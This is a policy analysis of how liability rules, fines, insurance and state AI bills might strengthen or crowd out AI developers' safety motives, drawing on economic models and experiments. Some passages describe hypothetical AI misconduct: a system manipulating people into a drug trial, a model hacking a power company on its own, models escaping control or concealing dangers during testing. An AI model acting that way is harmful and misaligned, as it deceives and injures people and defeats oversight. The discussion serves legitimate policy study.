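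One worry is that companies will take more risks if other companies are going to pay. Friedman's main answer is to make the company at fault pay everything it can before the others pay anything. He adds that companies already leave part of the cost of a disaster to the victims. Competitors are much better placed than victims to notice recklessness in advance and object to it.

His formula is a weaker part of the plan. It uses computing power and revenue, which measure a company's size, so a large careful company could owe more than a small reckless one. People who had worked hard to make their models safe might resent paying for a competitor that had not, and a sense of unfairness can crowd out good motives. Amodei wants courts to divide responsibility according to fault. A formula that gave credit for good results in independent evaluations would be fairer, and would give companies a reason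 to give evaluators access.

Shared liability also depends on what companies can find out about each other. Nuclear operators run similar plants and can lend engineers to inspect each other's, but an AI developer would be reluctant to show a competitor how it trains its models. Independent evaluators could report on safety to all of the companies without passing on trade secrets, though a company might not trust them to keep its secrets.

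### When a weak rule backfires

A law can make products less safe without changing anyone's motives. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular setting, such as a hospital. The developer invests in safety first, and the specialist can add more. Both care only about money, and they share the revenue.

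Suppose that without any rule, the developer brings safety to 4 and the specialist raises it to 6. A new law then requires the finished product to reach 5, but makes only the specialist responsible. Before the law, the developer went to 4 because the specialist would not have made up for a lower starting level. Now the specialist has to reach 5 wherever the developer stops, so the developer stops at 2, and the finished product ends up at 5 instead of 6.

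These figures are illustrative, but Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak rule on the specialist can have this effect across a wide class of cases. The effect occurs only if the required level is no higher than what the two would have reached anyway, and it does not occur when the rule applies only to the developer. If a suitably strong rule covers both, safety can improve and both can earn more, because each can invest without worrying that the other will take advantage.

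The model concerns a supplier and its customer, so it does not directly describe two competing developers, but it has a similar lesson about who should be covered. The California, New York and Illinois laws avoid this problem because they target large developers. A law that made hospitals and banks liable for the AI they use, but not the developers, could run into it.

### Rivals outside the rule

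American liability law will not reach every developer. A foreign company may have no assets in the United States for a court to seize. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be unable to stop people from removing the safeguards. If such companies can take business from a careful American one, a domestic law may protect it from only some of its careless rivals. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* leaves the question of which companies should belong to his scheme to its detailed design, and this may be the hardest part of that design.

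How much this matters depends on how much business the outsiders can take. In the game, a mission-driven company facing a careless rival is careful even without liability if caution loses it less than 2 in business. An outsider whose models were clearly worse might take only 1. One whose models were nearly as good might take 4, and then the company would be careful only if its own expected damages were above 2. It would also lose business to the outsider every year.

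According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the United States has a large enough lead over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down. Mowshowitz agrees. But expensive precautions would shrink that lead, and Amodei also says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. A company that believes this has an excuse for carelessness, and no American liability law can remove it.

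A legislature could try to put pressure on foreign developers by making American businesses liable for harm from the foreign models they use. Businesses would avoid models they could not trust if the liability were heavy. With light liability, the law would come close to the case that Laufer and colleagues warn about, in which the specialist has a duty and the developer has none.

Agreement between governments would deal with the problem more directly. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed an international organisation with the power to slow frontier development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. The United States and China have so far only set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Until they go further, domestic liability can reassure a careful American company about its American competitors, which may be the ones it worries about most. OpenAI and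 Anthropic compete for many of the same customers and researchers, and each would find it easier to slow down if it knew the other had to.

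## How the form and size of liability change its effect on motives

A law that covered every developer could make them expect to pay for most of a disaster or almost none of it. In Deffains and Fluet's model, an injurer under strict liability gives victims' losses a weight of *k* + *m*(1 − *k*), where *k* is the share of the harm it expects to pay for and *m* is how much it minds harm it does not pay for. Without liability, the weight is *m*. A law that lowers *m* therefore still makes a developer more careful, unless *m* falls far enough to cancel out the effect of the damages.

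### The break-even point

Suppose a law lowers the moral weight from *m* to *m*′. The developer takes the same care as before when *k* + *m*′(1 − *k*) = *m*. Solving for *m*′ gives (*m* − *k*)/(1 − *k*), so the moral weight can fall by a fraction of

*k*(1 − *m*) / (*m*(1 − *k*))

before the law makes the developer less careful. Deffains and Fluet do not make this calculation, because *m* never changes in their model. It also leaves out any concern for reputation.

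Fall in the moral weight that cancels out the law:

| Share of the harm the developer expects to pay (*k*) | If *m* starts at 0.3 | If *m* starts at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | No fall is large enough | 67% |
| 10% | 26% | 7.4% |
| 5% | 12% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 0.7% |

If *k* is larger than *m*, a developer that stopped caring about harm altogether would still be more careful than it was before the law. If *k* is 1 percent, a barely noticeable loss of concern would cancel out the effect of the damages, especially at a company that cared a lot to begin with.

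The same arithmetic applies when a law strengthens the developer's own motives. At *k* = 1 percent and *m* = 0.3, damages add only 0.007 to the weight the developer gives to harm. If the law also raised *m* from 0.3 to 0.33, the weight would rise by another 0.03, more than four times as much. When a developer expects to pay for very little of a catastrophe, the law's effect on its motives matters more than the damages, whether the law strengthens those motives or weakens them.

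But weak liability is dangerous only if people lose part of their motive as soon as there is any penalty. Suppose *m* starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 1 percent for each percentage point of the harm the developer has to pay for. Damages of any size then add more incentive than the fall in *m* removes. If the mere existence of the law also reduced *m* by a tenth, the developer would become less careful whenever it expected to pay for less than about 4 percent of the harm.

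### What determines the share

Injurers in Deffains and Fluet's 2013 model may escape a lawsuit, and those who lose one pay the full loss or everything they own, whichever is less. A legal cap on damages works like having fewer assets. The share of the harm a developer can expect to pay, *k*, is therefore the chance of being held liable multiplied by the fraction a court could make it pay.

A developer worth $50 billion with an even chance of being held liable would expect to pay for half of a $20 billion disaster, 5 percent of a $500 billion disaster and 0.5 percent of a $5 trillion one. If victims of the $500 billion disaster had only a one-in-ten chance of winning, the developer would expect to pay for 1 percent of the harm instead of 5 percent. The same law can therefore give a developer a strong reason to prevent moderate disasters but a very weak one to prevent the largest.

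### Very small payments

Some experiments suggest that people lose motivation as soon as money is involved. In *Pay Enough* (1998), Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 students in Haifa a 50-question quiz and a flat fee for taking part. Students who got nothing extra answered an average of 28.4 questions correctly, while those who got a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer averaged 23.1. Paying one shekel per correct answer raised the average to 34.7, and paying three shekels did not raise it further.

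The researchers found the same pattern among pairs of high-school students who collected money for charity from door to door. Unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels, compared with 154 for pairs paid a sum equal to 1 percent of what they collected and 219 for pairs paid 10 percent. In both experiments, the drop under the smallest payment was only marginally significant, as chance alone would produce a difference that large just under one time in ten.

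Paying students a tenth of a shekel for the quiz seems to have made a few of them give up, rather than making most of them try a little less hard. Eleven of the 40 paid students got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six of the 40 unpaid students. Without these low scorers, the difference between the two groups was no longer significant. If a weak liability law had a similar effect, most of a developer's staff might care about safety as much as ever, and the result would depend on whether the few who stopped caring were the ones who approved releases.

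People also failed to predict this effect. Gneezy and Rustichini told 53 other students that they would earn a shekel for each question a partner got right, and let them offer the partner a tenth of it. Forty-six chose to pay. A legislator could just as easily assume that a small penalty is better than none.

A much larger experiment found no such drop. In *What Motivates Effort?* (2017), DellaVigna and Pope recruited 9,861 people online to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, under 18 conditions. A bonus of a tenth of a cent per hundred points, two or three cents in all, raised effort by 24 percent over no bonus. The 208 academic experts who forecast the results had expected, on average, about 12 percent less effort than people put in, and a sizeable share expected the bonus to reduce effort. In *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* (2023), Zack Dorner and Emily Lancsar tested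 members of the general public and found support, on average, for the rule "pay, but not too much", nearly the opposite of Gneezy and Rustichini's advice.

The people who pressed keys were doing a dull task on a website they used to earn money, so they probably had little other motivation to lose. Collecting for charity is closer to working on safety for its own sake. But all these experimenters rewarded people for effort rather than charging them for causing harm. The evidence that tiny incentives backfire is too weak for us to assume that a small penalty would backfire at an AI company.

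### Contracts that courts enforce half the time

In *More Order with Less Law*, Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) varied the chance that a player who broke a contract would have to pay. They had 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard play a game in which the first player chose whether to make a contract with the second. If the first player declined, both got 50 cents. If the first player made one and the second honoured it, each got $1.50. If the second player broke it, a random draw decided whether the contract was enforced. If it was, the first player still got $1.50 and the second got $1.20. If it wasn't, the first got 20 cents and the second got $2.50.

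The chance of enforcement was 10, 50 or 90 percent. At 90 percent, breaking a contract was not profitable. At 50 percent, it was profitable, but the first player could still expect 85 cents from a partner who was certain to break the contract, and so did not need to worry about whom to trust. At 10 percent, the first player could expect only 33 cents from a dishonest partner, which was worse than declining. Bohnet and colleagues predicted that honesty would spread under weak enforcement, because only trustworthy people would get contracts, and would die out under medium enforcement, because dishonest people would earn more.

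| Chance of enforcement | Share of contracts honoured | Honoured contracts as a share of all possible contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 26% |
| 50% | 32% | 30% |
| 90% | 86% | 86% |

(First three rounds, with new partners each round.)

People who had made a contract were least likely to honour it under medium enforcement. But under weak enforcement, first players declined to make a contract about half the time, so slightly fewer contracts were honoured overall than under medium enforcement.

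The researchers then lowered the chance of enforcement to 10 percent for everyone. At Berkeley, where they had tried all three levels, players who had faced weak enforcement honoured 13 of 17 contracts over the next three rounds, compared with 10 of 27 for those who had faced strong enforcement and 2 of 12 for those who had faced medium enforcement. These numbers are small, and each comes from a single group. Players were also anonymous and learned only how the group had behaved. They couldn't pick out honest partners, so the predicted mechanism can't be the whole explanation.

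Weak liability would not protect victims of an AI catastrophe by making them more selective, because they could not have opted out. A developer's business customers, however, can choose which developer to buy from. If a hospital expects compensation when a model fails, it may stop asking how carefully the developer tests, and careful testing will no longer help a developer win its business. Bohnet and colleagues' experiment had no group without enforcement, so it cannot show whether a weak law is worse than none.

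### When parent companies stopped paying for pollution

Evidence on the other side comes from real companies. American law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million each. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to charge a parent company for the clean-up when its subsidiary could not pay. Some regional courts had already used a similar rule, so the decision changed the law in only part of the country. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to compare plants with the same parent company, or the same chemicals, in different regions.

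Over the next five years, plants in the regions where the law had changed released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than plants elsewhere. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Their output and employment did not noticeably change. The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries in poor financial health, where a parent's liability had mattered most.

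If liability had crowded out a strong wish not to pollute, and that wish had returned when liability weakened, pollution should have risen by less than this or even fallen. The study is therefore good evidence against large net crowding out that reverses when liability weakens, but weaker evidence against crowding out that lasts. Parents in Haifa went on arriving late after the fine ended, and managers who had stopped caring about pollution might similarly not start again. In that case, the study would show what happens when a company that has already lost its moral reason to be careful loses the financial one too.

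Most of the companies were also ordinary manufacturers that had not been founded with a promise to avoid contaminating the ground. The result is most useful as a warning about *k*, because an AI developer could put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, and a court might then be unable to reach the rest of the company's money.

### Prices and sanctions

Two laws that cost a developer the same amount may still affect its motives differently. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which is the cost of doing something the law permits, from a sanction, which is a punishment for doing something it forbids. Most people think of a parking ticket as more like a price and a fine for drunk driving as a sanction, according to a summary of Cooter's article. A sanction makes the cost jump as soon as someone crosses into forbidden behaviour,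 while a price, Living Economics notes, involves no such jump. Some people still treat sanctions as prices and work out whether breaking the rule is worth the risk of getting caught.

In *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* (1999), Cooter argues that if the law permits an activity, the injurer should be free to choose it but should pay the victim's full loss. If the law forbids the activity, the payment should exceed the injurer's gain, so that nobody would choose to do it.

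Whether a developer pays for a disaster or for the release that risks one matters a great deal when disasters are rare. Suppose a forbidden release would earn $200 million and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster. If the developer pays only after a disaster, the payment has to exceed $200 billion to make the release unprofitable, which is four times the assets of a $50 billion company. If it is fined for the release itself, whether or not anything goes wrong, just over $200 million is enough, or just over $400 million if regulators catch only half of such releases. The developer can pay that, and the fine punishes its decision rather than its bad luck.

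Cooter also doubts that damages can compensate for a death, since no sum would make a parent indifferent to losing a child. He suggests calculating damages from the care that people expect. If they expect a company to spend $100 to reduce the chance of a child's death by one in 10,000, damages should be $1 million. By the same method, if society expected a developer to spend $10 million on a safeguard that reduced the chance of a disaster by one in 10,000, damages for the disaster should be $100 billion. A court that explained its award this way would be enforcing a standard of care, and executives might be less inclined to see the sum as the price of the victims' lives.

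### Strict liability and negligence

A court can impose strict liability without finding that a developer did anything wrong, so executives can easily see the damages as a price. A negligence verdict is much closer to a sanction because it requires a finding that the developer was at fault.

In Deffains and Fluet's 2015 paper, fault-based rules work better when most people condemn the behaviour and offenders dread the stigma. If the stigma is strong enough, a guilty verdict can deter them without a fine. Strict liability may work better when few people care. Nearly everyone would condemn a company for causing thousands of deaths, but people agree much less about how many weeks it should spend testing a model. Until they agree more, a verdict that a developer tested too little may carry little stigma.

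They also find that a larger fine always reduces stigma. More people without morals then obey the law to save money, so a clean record is weaker evidence of good character. A verdict of carelessness does more harm to a defendant's reputation when carelessness is rare, so in their 2013 paper they recommend that victims should have to prove it in those cases, with stronger evidence than civil courts normally require. This conflicts with presuming that a developer was careless if it skipped a standard test. The presumption would encourage testing, but if a developer lost a case because of it, the public might conclude that the developer had lost on a technicality.

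A negligence rule may also leave a developer with no legal reason to do more than its competitors do. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts ask narrow questions about care. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil thinks a developer that ran all the usual tests would probably not be liable for a disaster, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail. *k* would then be zero for precautions beyond the usual ones, and only the developer's own motives would lead it to take them. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability instead, as they do to people who use dynamite or keep tigers.

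The evidence does not clearly favour either rule. In the experiment in Quebec and Strasbourg, people seemed to mind harm more under both. Akey and Appel cite research by Alberini and Austin (2002) that linked strict liability to fewer environmental accidents among real companies, but that result does not show how liability affected motives.

### Damages and fines

A fine can be imposed before anyone has been hurt, and a legislature can base it on what the company did or gained rather than on what a victim lost. A company learns from damages that it owes something to particular people, and from a fine that it has broken a public rule.

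Kornhauser and colleagues' results suggest that paying an outsider does more for motives than paying the victim, while the Bonn results suggest the opposite. Neither experiment involved more victims than anyone could compensate. After a catastrophe on that scale, most of the harm would go uncompensated under either system, so the choice of whom to pay would matter less for guilt than for whether the company could be made to pay in time to prevent the disaster.

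### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes a way to charge developers for catastrophes that would bankrupt them or leave nobody to sue. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for that risk. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part when it cannot recruit enough of them honestly. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The harm is limited, but it shows that the developer released a system that deceives people to achieve its goals.

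The proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion and the developer can pay at most $50 billion at a time. If it expects ten near misses for every catastrophe and pays the maximum for each, it would pay $500 billion, or a tenth of the harm. With a hundred near misses, it would pay for all the harm. Without punitive damages, it would pay for 1 percent at most. Weil admits that ten near misses per catastrophe would probably be too few to make developers guard against the most extreme risks.

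Punitive damages would make clear that taking the risk was wrong, even though the worst did not happen. Many insurance policies exclude them and some states forbid companies to insure against them, so a developer would find it harder to treat them as a routine expense. Cooter thinks they let a court express anger, which can change what people expect of one another. But he finds that juries are much better at deciding whether to punish than how much. Punitive damages in recent American cases had ranged from 0.1 to 410,000 times the compensation. Under Weil's proposal, a court would have to estimate the probability and cost of a disaster that had never happened.

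A developer could also respond by preventing the near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. For instance, it might train a model not to deceive people in drug trials without finding out why the model deceived anyone at all. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees this is a problem. He wants punitive damages to depend heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm would also make the catastrophe less likely.

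Weil's proposal would also punish companies for the kind of event that aviation authorities encourage pilots to report. A researcher who discovered that a minor accident had nearly been a disaster would have evidence that could cost her employer billions. Courts could reduce the award against developers that reported the event promptly, as the FAA waives penalties for pilots who report. No court has adopted the proposal, so there is no direct evidence of how it would affect developers.

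### A cap on liability

Congress took nearly the opposite approach to nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what nuclear operators have to pay after an accident and helps victims recover their losses more easily and quickly. Weil thinks a cap like this makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. He adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but that nobody can yet write rules that would make frontier AI safe.

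A cap lowers *k* only if it is below what the company could have paid. For a developer worth $50 billion, a $60 billion cap changes nothing. A lower cap can even raise *k* if the law also makes payment more certain. If the developer causes $500 billion of damage and victims have a 30 percent chance of winning, it expects to pay $15 billion, or 3 percent of the harm. If a new law capped its liability at $25 billion but made it pay regardless of fault, it would expect to pay 5 percent.

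A liability cap could still weaken a developer's commitment to safety. The company's leaders would know the most a catastrophe could cost in court, and they might relax, as the Haifa parents may have done. They could also take the cap as a sign that legislators think the technology is worth some disasters. Nuclear operators kept improving their safety under Price-Anderson, but regulators could shut them down and competitors inspected their plants, so their record does not show that a cap is harmless.

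### Insurance and the yearly premium

Insurance makes a developer pay a premium every year instead of a much larger sum after a disaster. If the chance of a $50 billion payout is one in a thousand each year, a fair annual premium is $50 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the developer $25 million a year. An annual bill could influence executives who cannot take a remote disaster seriously.

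A premium is also the form of liability most like a price, because the company pays it before anyone has been hurt and without being accused of anything. Worse, insurance could relieve the developer's guilt without giving it a financial reason to prevent the accident. Suppose an insurer covers 40 percent of the harm, charges the same premium however careful the developer is, and relieves guilt as fully by paying as the developer would by paying itself. A developer with an *m* of 0.3 then gives harm a weight of only 0.18 (0.3 × 0.6). In the invented example, the chance of disaster rises from 3.2 percent with no liability to 5.3 percent with this insurance.

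The premium therefore has to reflect the developer's own behaviour. If it fully reflected the risk, the weight would be 0.4 + 0.18, or 0.58, and the chance of disaster would fall to 1.7 percent. The break-even point comes when extra care saves the developer 30 percent of what it saves the insurer, a share equal to the developer's moral weight. A developer that cared more would need a premium tied more closely to its behaviour.

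Insurers can encourage a company to be safer by inspecting it, charging it less if it is safer, making it bear part of each loss, and refusing cover if it ignores their standards. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects cases in which insurers enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. In other cases, they set premiums too low in order to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the article.

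Trout concludes that developers should have to insure against catastrophes, but not necessarily against routine harms. Trout's ideal insurer would be a single specialised company owned jointly by the developers, so that each had a reason to worry about the others. Trout would not let a developer rely on an insurance company it alone owned. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil also wants insurance to be required, with the amount rising as models gain dangerous abilities.

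Insurers would find it difficult to price AI liability coverage, because they have no history of AI catastrophes to learn from. Their inspections could also annoy engineers as much as a regulator's would. But if the inspectors came from other companies in the same industry, as they do in nuclear power, engineers might be more willing to accept their criticism.

### Fines under the state AI laws

New York's RAISE Act caps the fine for a developer's first violation at $1 million. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in that much in about 18 hours, and one with $50 billion does so in about ten minutes. When Anthropic filed to go public, it had 131,000 times the maximum fine on hand.

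As a price, this fine is far too low. If a developer could save $5 million by skipping a test that its framework requires, it would save more than it paid even if the state caught every violation. Cooter's rule for forbidden behaviour would require a fine of more than $5 million, or more than $10 million if the state caught only half of such violations.

The fines might still work as sanctions. If people already think a company should keep its safety promises, a public finding that it broke one could hurt the company more than the fine does. Deffains and Fluet's model suggests that a small fine preserves more of this stigma than a large one. A violation could also help victims win a later lawsuit, which would raise *k* for a real disaster by much more than the fine would. No study has measured either effect on AI developers.

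A legislature could instead require testing and back that requirement with serious liability. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that does not know how much harm its new system will do to others. If the developer can always pay for the harm, liability alone leads it to make the best choices for society. If it can't always pay, liability works nearly as well when testing is cheap and the law requires the developer to test the system on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone.

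Testing helps because it turns a remote risk into a known one. Suppose a release would earn $200 million and one model in a thousand is certain to cause a catastrophe. A developer worth $50 billion that doesn't know which kind it has expects to lose $50 million, so it releases the model. If a test shows that the model is the dangerous kind, the developer expects to lose all $50 billion and holds it back. Its financial interest is enough to motivate that decision, even if it couldn't pay for the whole disaster.

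The model assumes that a test reveals the harm perfectly. A test on a few users could miss a danger that appears only when millions of people use a system, or one that the system conceals. The developer's own motives would still matter for such dangers, and a law requiring the test might give the developer's leaders an excuse to stop looking once the system had passed.

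## What AI developers have done when liability was proposed or imposed

If legal exposure crowds out a developer's intrinsic safety motive, outsiders may be able to see signs of it. After a law makes a company liable for harm, or lets the state fine it for breaking a safety promise, the company might weaken the promise or start defending its safety decisions in terms of cost. If legal exposure strengthens that motive instead, the company should make firmer promises or do more safety work than the law requires.

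These signs can mislead, because lawyers may persuade a company to promise less while its engineers work as carefully as before, and a company may do extra work only to impress a regulator. Companies' statements to legislators are worse evidence, because they show which laws the companies want, not how a law would affect their motives. A company that wants to avoid harm might oppose a badly written bill, and one that doesn't care might support damages it never expects to pay.

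### The letters on SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to require developers of the most expensive models to follow written safety protocols and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The bill would have let the attorney general sue developers that failed to do so.

In July, Anthropic wrote that it did not support the bill in its current form. It wanted legislators to deter companies by holding them responsible for actual catastrophes, rather than enforce safety measures before any harm had happened. Legislators made many but not all of the changes it asked for. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". It argued that tying safety protocols to liability would give companies a real incentive to take foreseeable risks seriously. This was a prediction about the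 industry, and Anthropic may have been thinking mainly of its competitors, so it doesn't show whether liability would make Anthropic's own staff care more or less about safety.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of the same date, which began by restating its founding goal of safe artificial general intelligence for the benefit of humanity. In Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He wanted federal rules instead. According to ThePrint, OpenAI also complained that the bill would create legal uncertainty.

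Wiener replied that the bill "asks large AI labs to do what they've already committed to doing", according to Techyes' *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*. A company that intends to keep its commitments might still oppose such a bill because it doesn't want a court to decide, after a disaster, whether it kept them. Another possible reason, based on cognitive evaluation theory, is that people can resent being forced to do what they already do by choice. Kwon's argument was about the economy and which government should regulate, so it isn't evidence of such resentment.

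Newsom vetoed the bill in September, and neither company ever had to work under it.

### Immunity for catastrophes in Illinois

In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which would have reduced AI developers' liability. A developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, it would have had to publish and follow a safety protocol before releasing the model, and publish a report on the model's risks at release.

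A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to result either from someone using the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, without meaningful human involvement, that would be a crime if a person did it.

The bill would therefore have protected developers from the largest claims but not from smaller ones. Suppose a developer tests a model carelessly, and the model breaks into a power company's computers on its own and wrecks the company's equipment. If the damage came to $900 million, the power company could sue for all of it, but if it came to $1.1 billion, the developer would owe nothing as long as it had published its documents and followed its protocol.

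For disasters above the threshold, any developer that was not reckless would have expected to pay for almost none of the harm (*k* close to zero), so nearly all of its reason for care would have had to come from its own motives. On the earlier figures, a developer with a moral weight of 0.3 that expects to pay for 5 percent of the harm is more careful under liability unless liability reduces that weight by more than 12 percent. Anyone defending the bill on the grounds that liability crowds out moral motives would need evidence of a loss at least that large.

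SB 3444 would also have rewarded developers for keeping their promises, by granting immunity to those that followed their own protocols. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that costs more than that, and has an even chance of losing the resulting lawsuit. Its expected damages are $25 million, far more than any fine under the state AI laws, and it could have avoided them by following its protocol. But the developer would have written the protocol itself. The bill listed the topics a protocol had to cover and set no minimum level of safety, so a company could have earned the same immunity by promising very little.

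### OpenAI and Anthropic on opposite sides

SB 3444 was on the agenda with several stricter bills at a hearing in April. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, describes SB 3444 as an OpenAI initiative. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of OpenAI's global affairs team, testified in favour of the bill. She argued for federal regulation to avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", and said state laws could help if they moved towards a federal system (PPC Land, 2026). A spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

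SB 3444 fitted a position OpenAI already held, though it added immunity. A developer could meet the bill's conditions by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had asked Newsom in August 2025 to let developers satisfy California's rules in a similar way, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*.

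Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state governments, told Fortune it was a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would have required large developers to publish and follow a plan to protect the public and children. They would also have had to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer would have been liable if its model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

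Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444, which would have protected it from ruin, does not prove that it has a stronger safety motive than OpenAI. A developer that thinks it is more careful than its competitors expects to pay less under liability than they do, and could gain from a law that makes them pay. Anthropic also markets itself as the safety-minded company and gets most of its revenue from businesses, so it had less reason than OpenAI to fear a rule about children. Experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic risked little by opposing it.

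The law professors Munis interviewed criticized the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for highly dangerous activities does not typically depend on the defendant's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Weil, who favours strict liability, called the bill "pretty indefensible". Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90 percent of people it had polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability.

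Even Cunningham wrote to Politico that it was "highly unlikely that the final product will include sweeping liability relief". The bill went back to the Assignments committee on May 22 without a vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

Six weeks later, Illinois's governor signed SB 315, which will require yearly independent audits. The auditors will check whether each company follows its own safety framework, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. OpenAI endorsed this law too, calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws" (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). In early June, OpenAI had also published a plan for a federal framework that would write recent state laws into national law (Khan, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

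Within a few months, OpenAI supported both immunity from damages and outside audits of whether it follows its own framework. It may prefer duties it can plan for to lawsuits it can't predict, as companies of all kinds often do. A company that intended to ignore its own framework would have an obvious reason to oppose audits. But OpenAI may have expected the audit law to pass anyway, in which case it lost nothing by endorsing it.

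### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

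These numbers look like the ones in Illinois's SB 3444, which marked the point at which a developer would stop being liable. In Anthropic's draft, they mark the point at which the government may step in before any harm has happened, and they don't limit what victims can recover afterwards. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the threshold "does not absolve companies of liability" and that the draft preserves state common law on the subject. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length.

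That matches the policy proposals on which Anthropic based the draft. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its *Advanced AI Framework* in June that following federal rules should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law. Under this proposal, a developer that met every federal requirement could still lose a negligence suit. The company also wanted fines to grow with a developer's worldwide revenue, which would make them much larger than the fines it faces under state law.

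The draft would still have removed some of the legal pressure on developers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that it would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. People could sue Anthropic after a disaster, but it would be hard to block a dangerous release beforehand. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how the order might harm the developer.

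Anthropic had taken a similar position in July 2024, when it asked California to punish actual catastrophes rather than enforce safety measures in advance. This suggests that the company did not adopt the division in response to the new state laws. But liability after the fact is least effective for disasters that would bankrupt a developer or leave nobody to sue, which are the ones Anthropic says it worries about most.

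The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's proposals of four months earlier. In June the company had suggested that the government license evaluators or set standards for them. The draft let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. Cimino replied that the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. He promised to revise the wording on state laws, and agreed that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody uses the power.

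Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its concern for safety. He also suggests a more specific reason, that the executive branch had targeted the company. In June the government had forced it to withdraw its newest models for almost three weeks. A company with that experience might want a court to check the Commerce Department's power over it, however much it cared about safety. Neither explanation involves liability, which the draft largely left alone.

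### Frameworks before and after SB 53

SB 53 comes closer to a test because it made companies' existing public promises enforceable in January 2026. At least one developer, Anthropic, endorsed the bill before it passed.

A developer can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the law crowded out developers' own motives for safety, their frameworks might become weaker after it took effect.

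Some changes to published safety frameworks:

| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, except in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state's reckless development |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Said it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones |
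| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Removed its commitment to pause |

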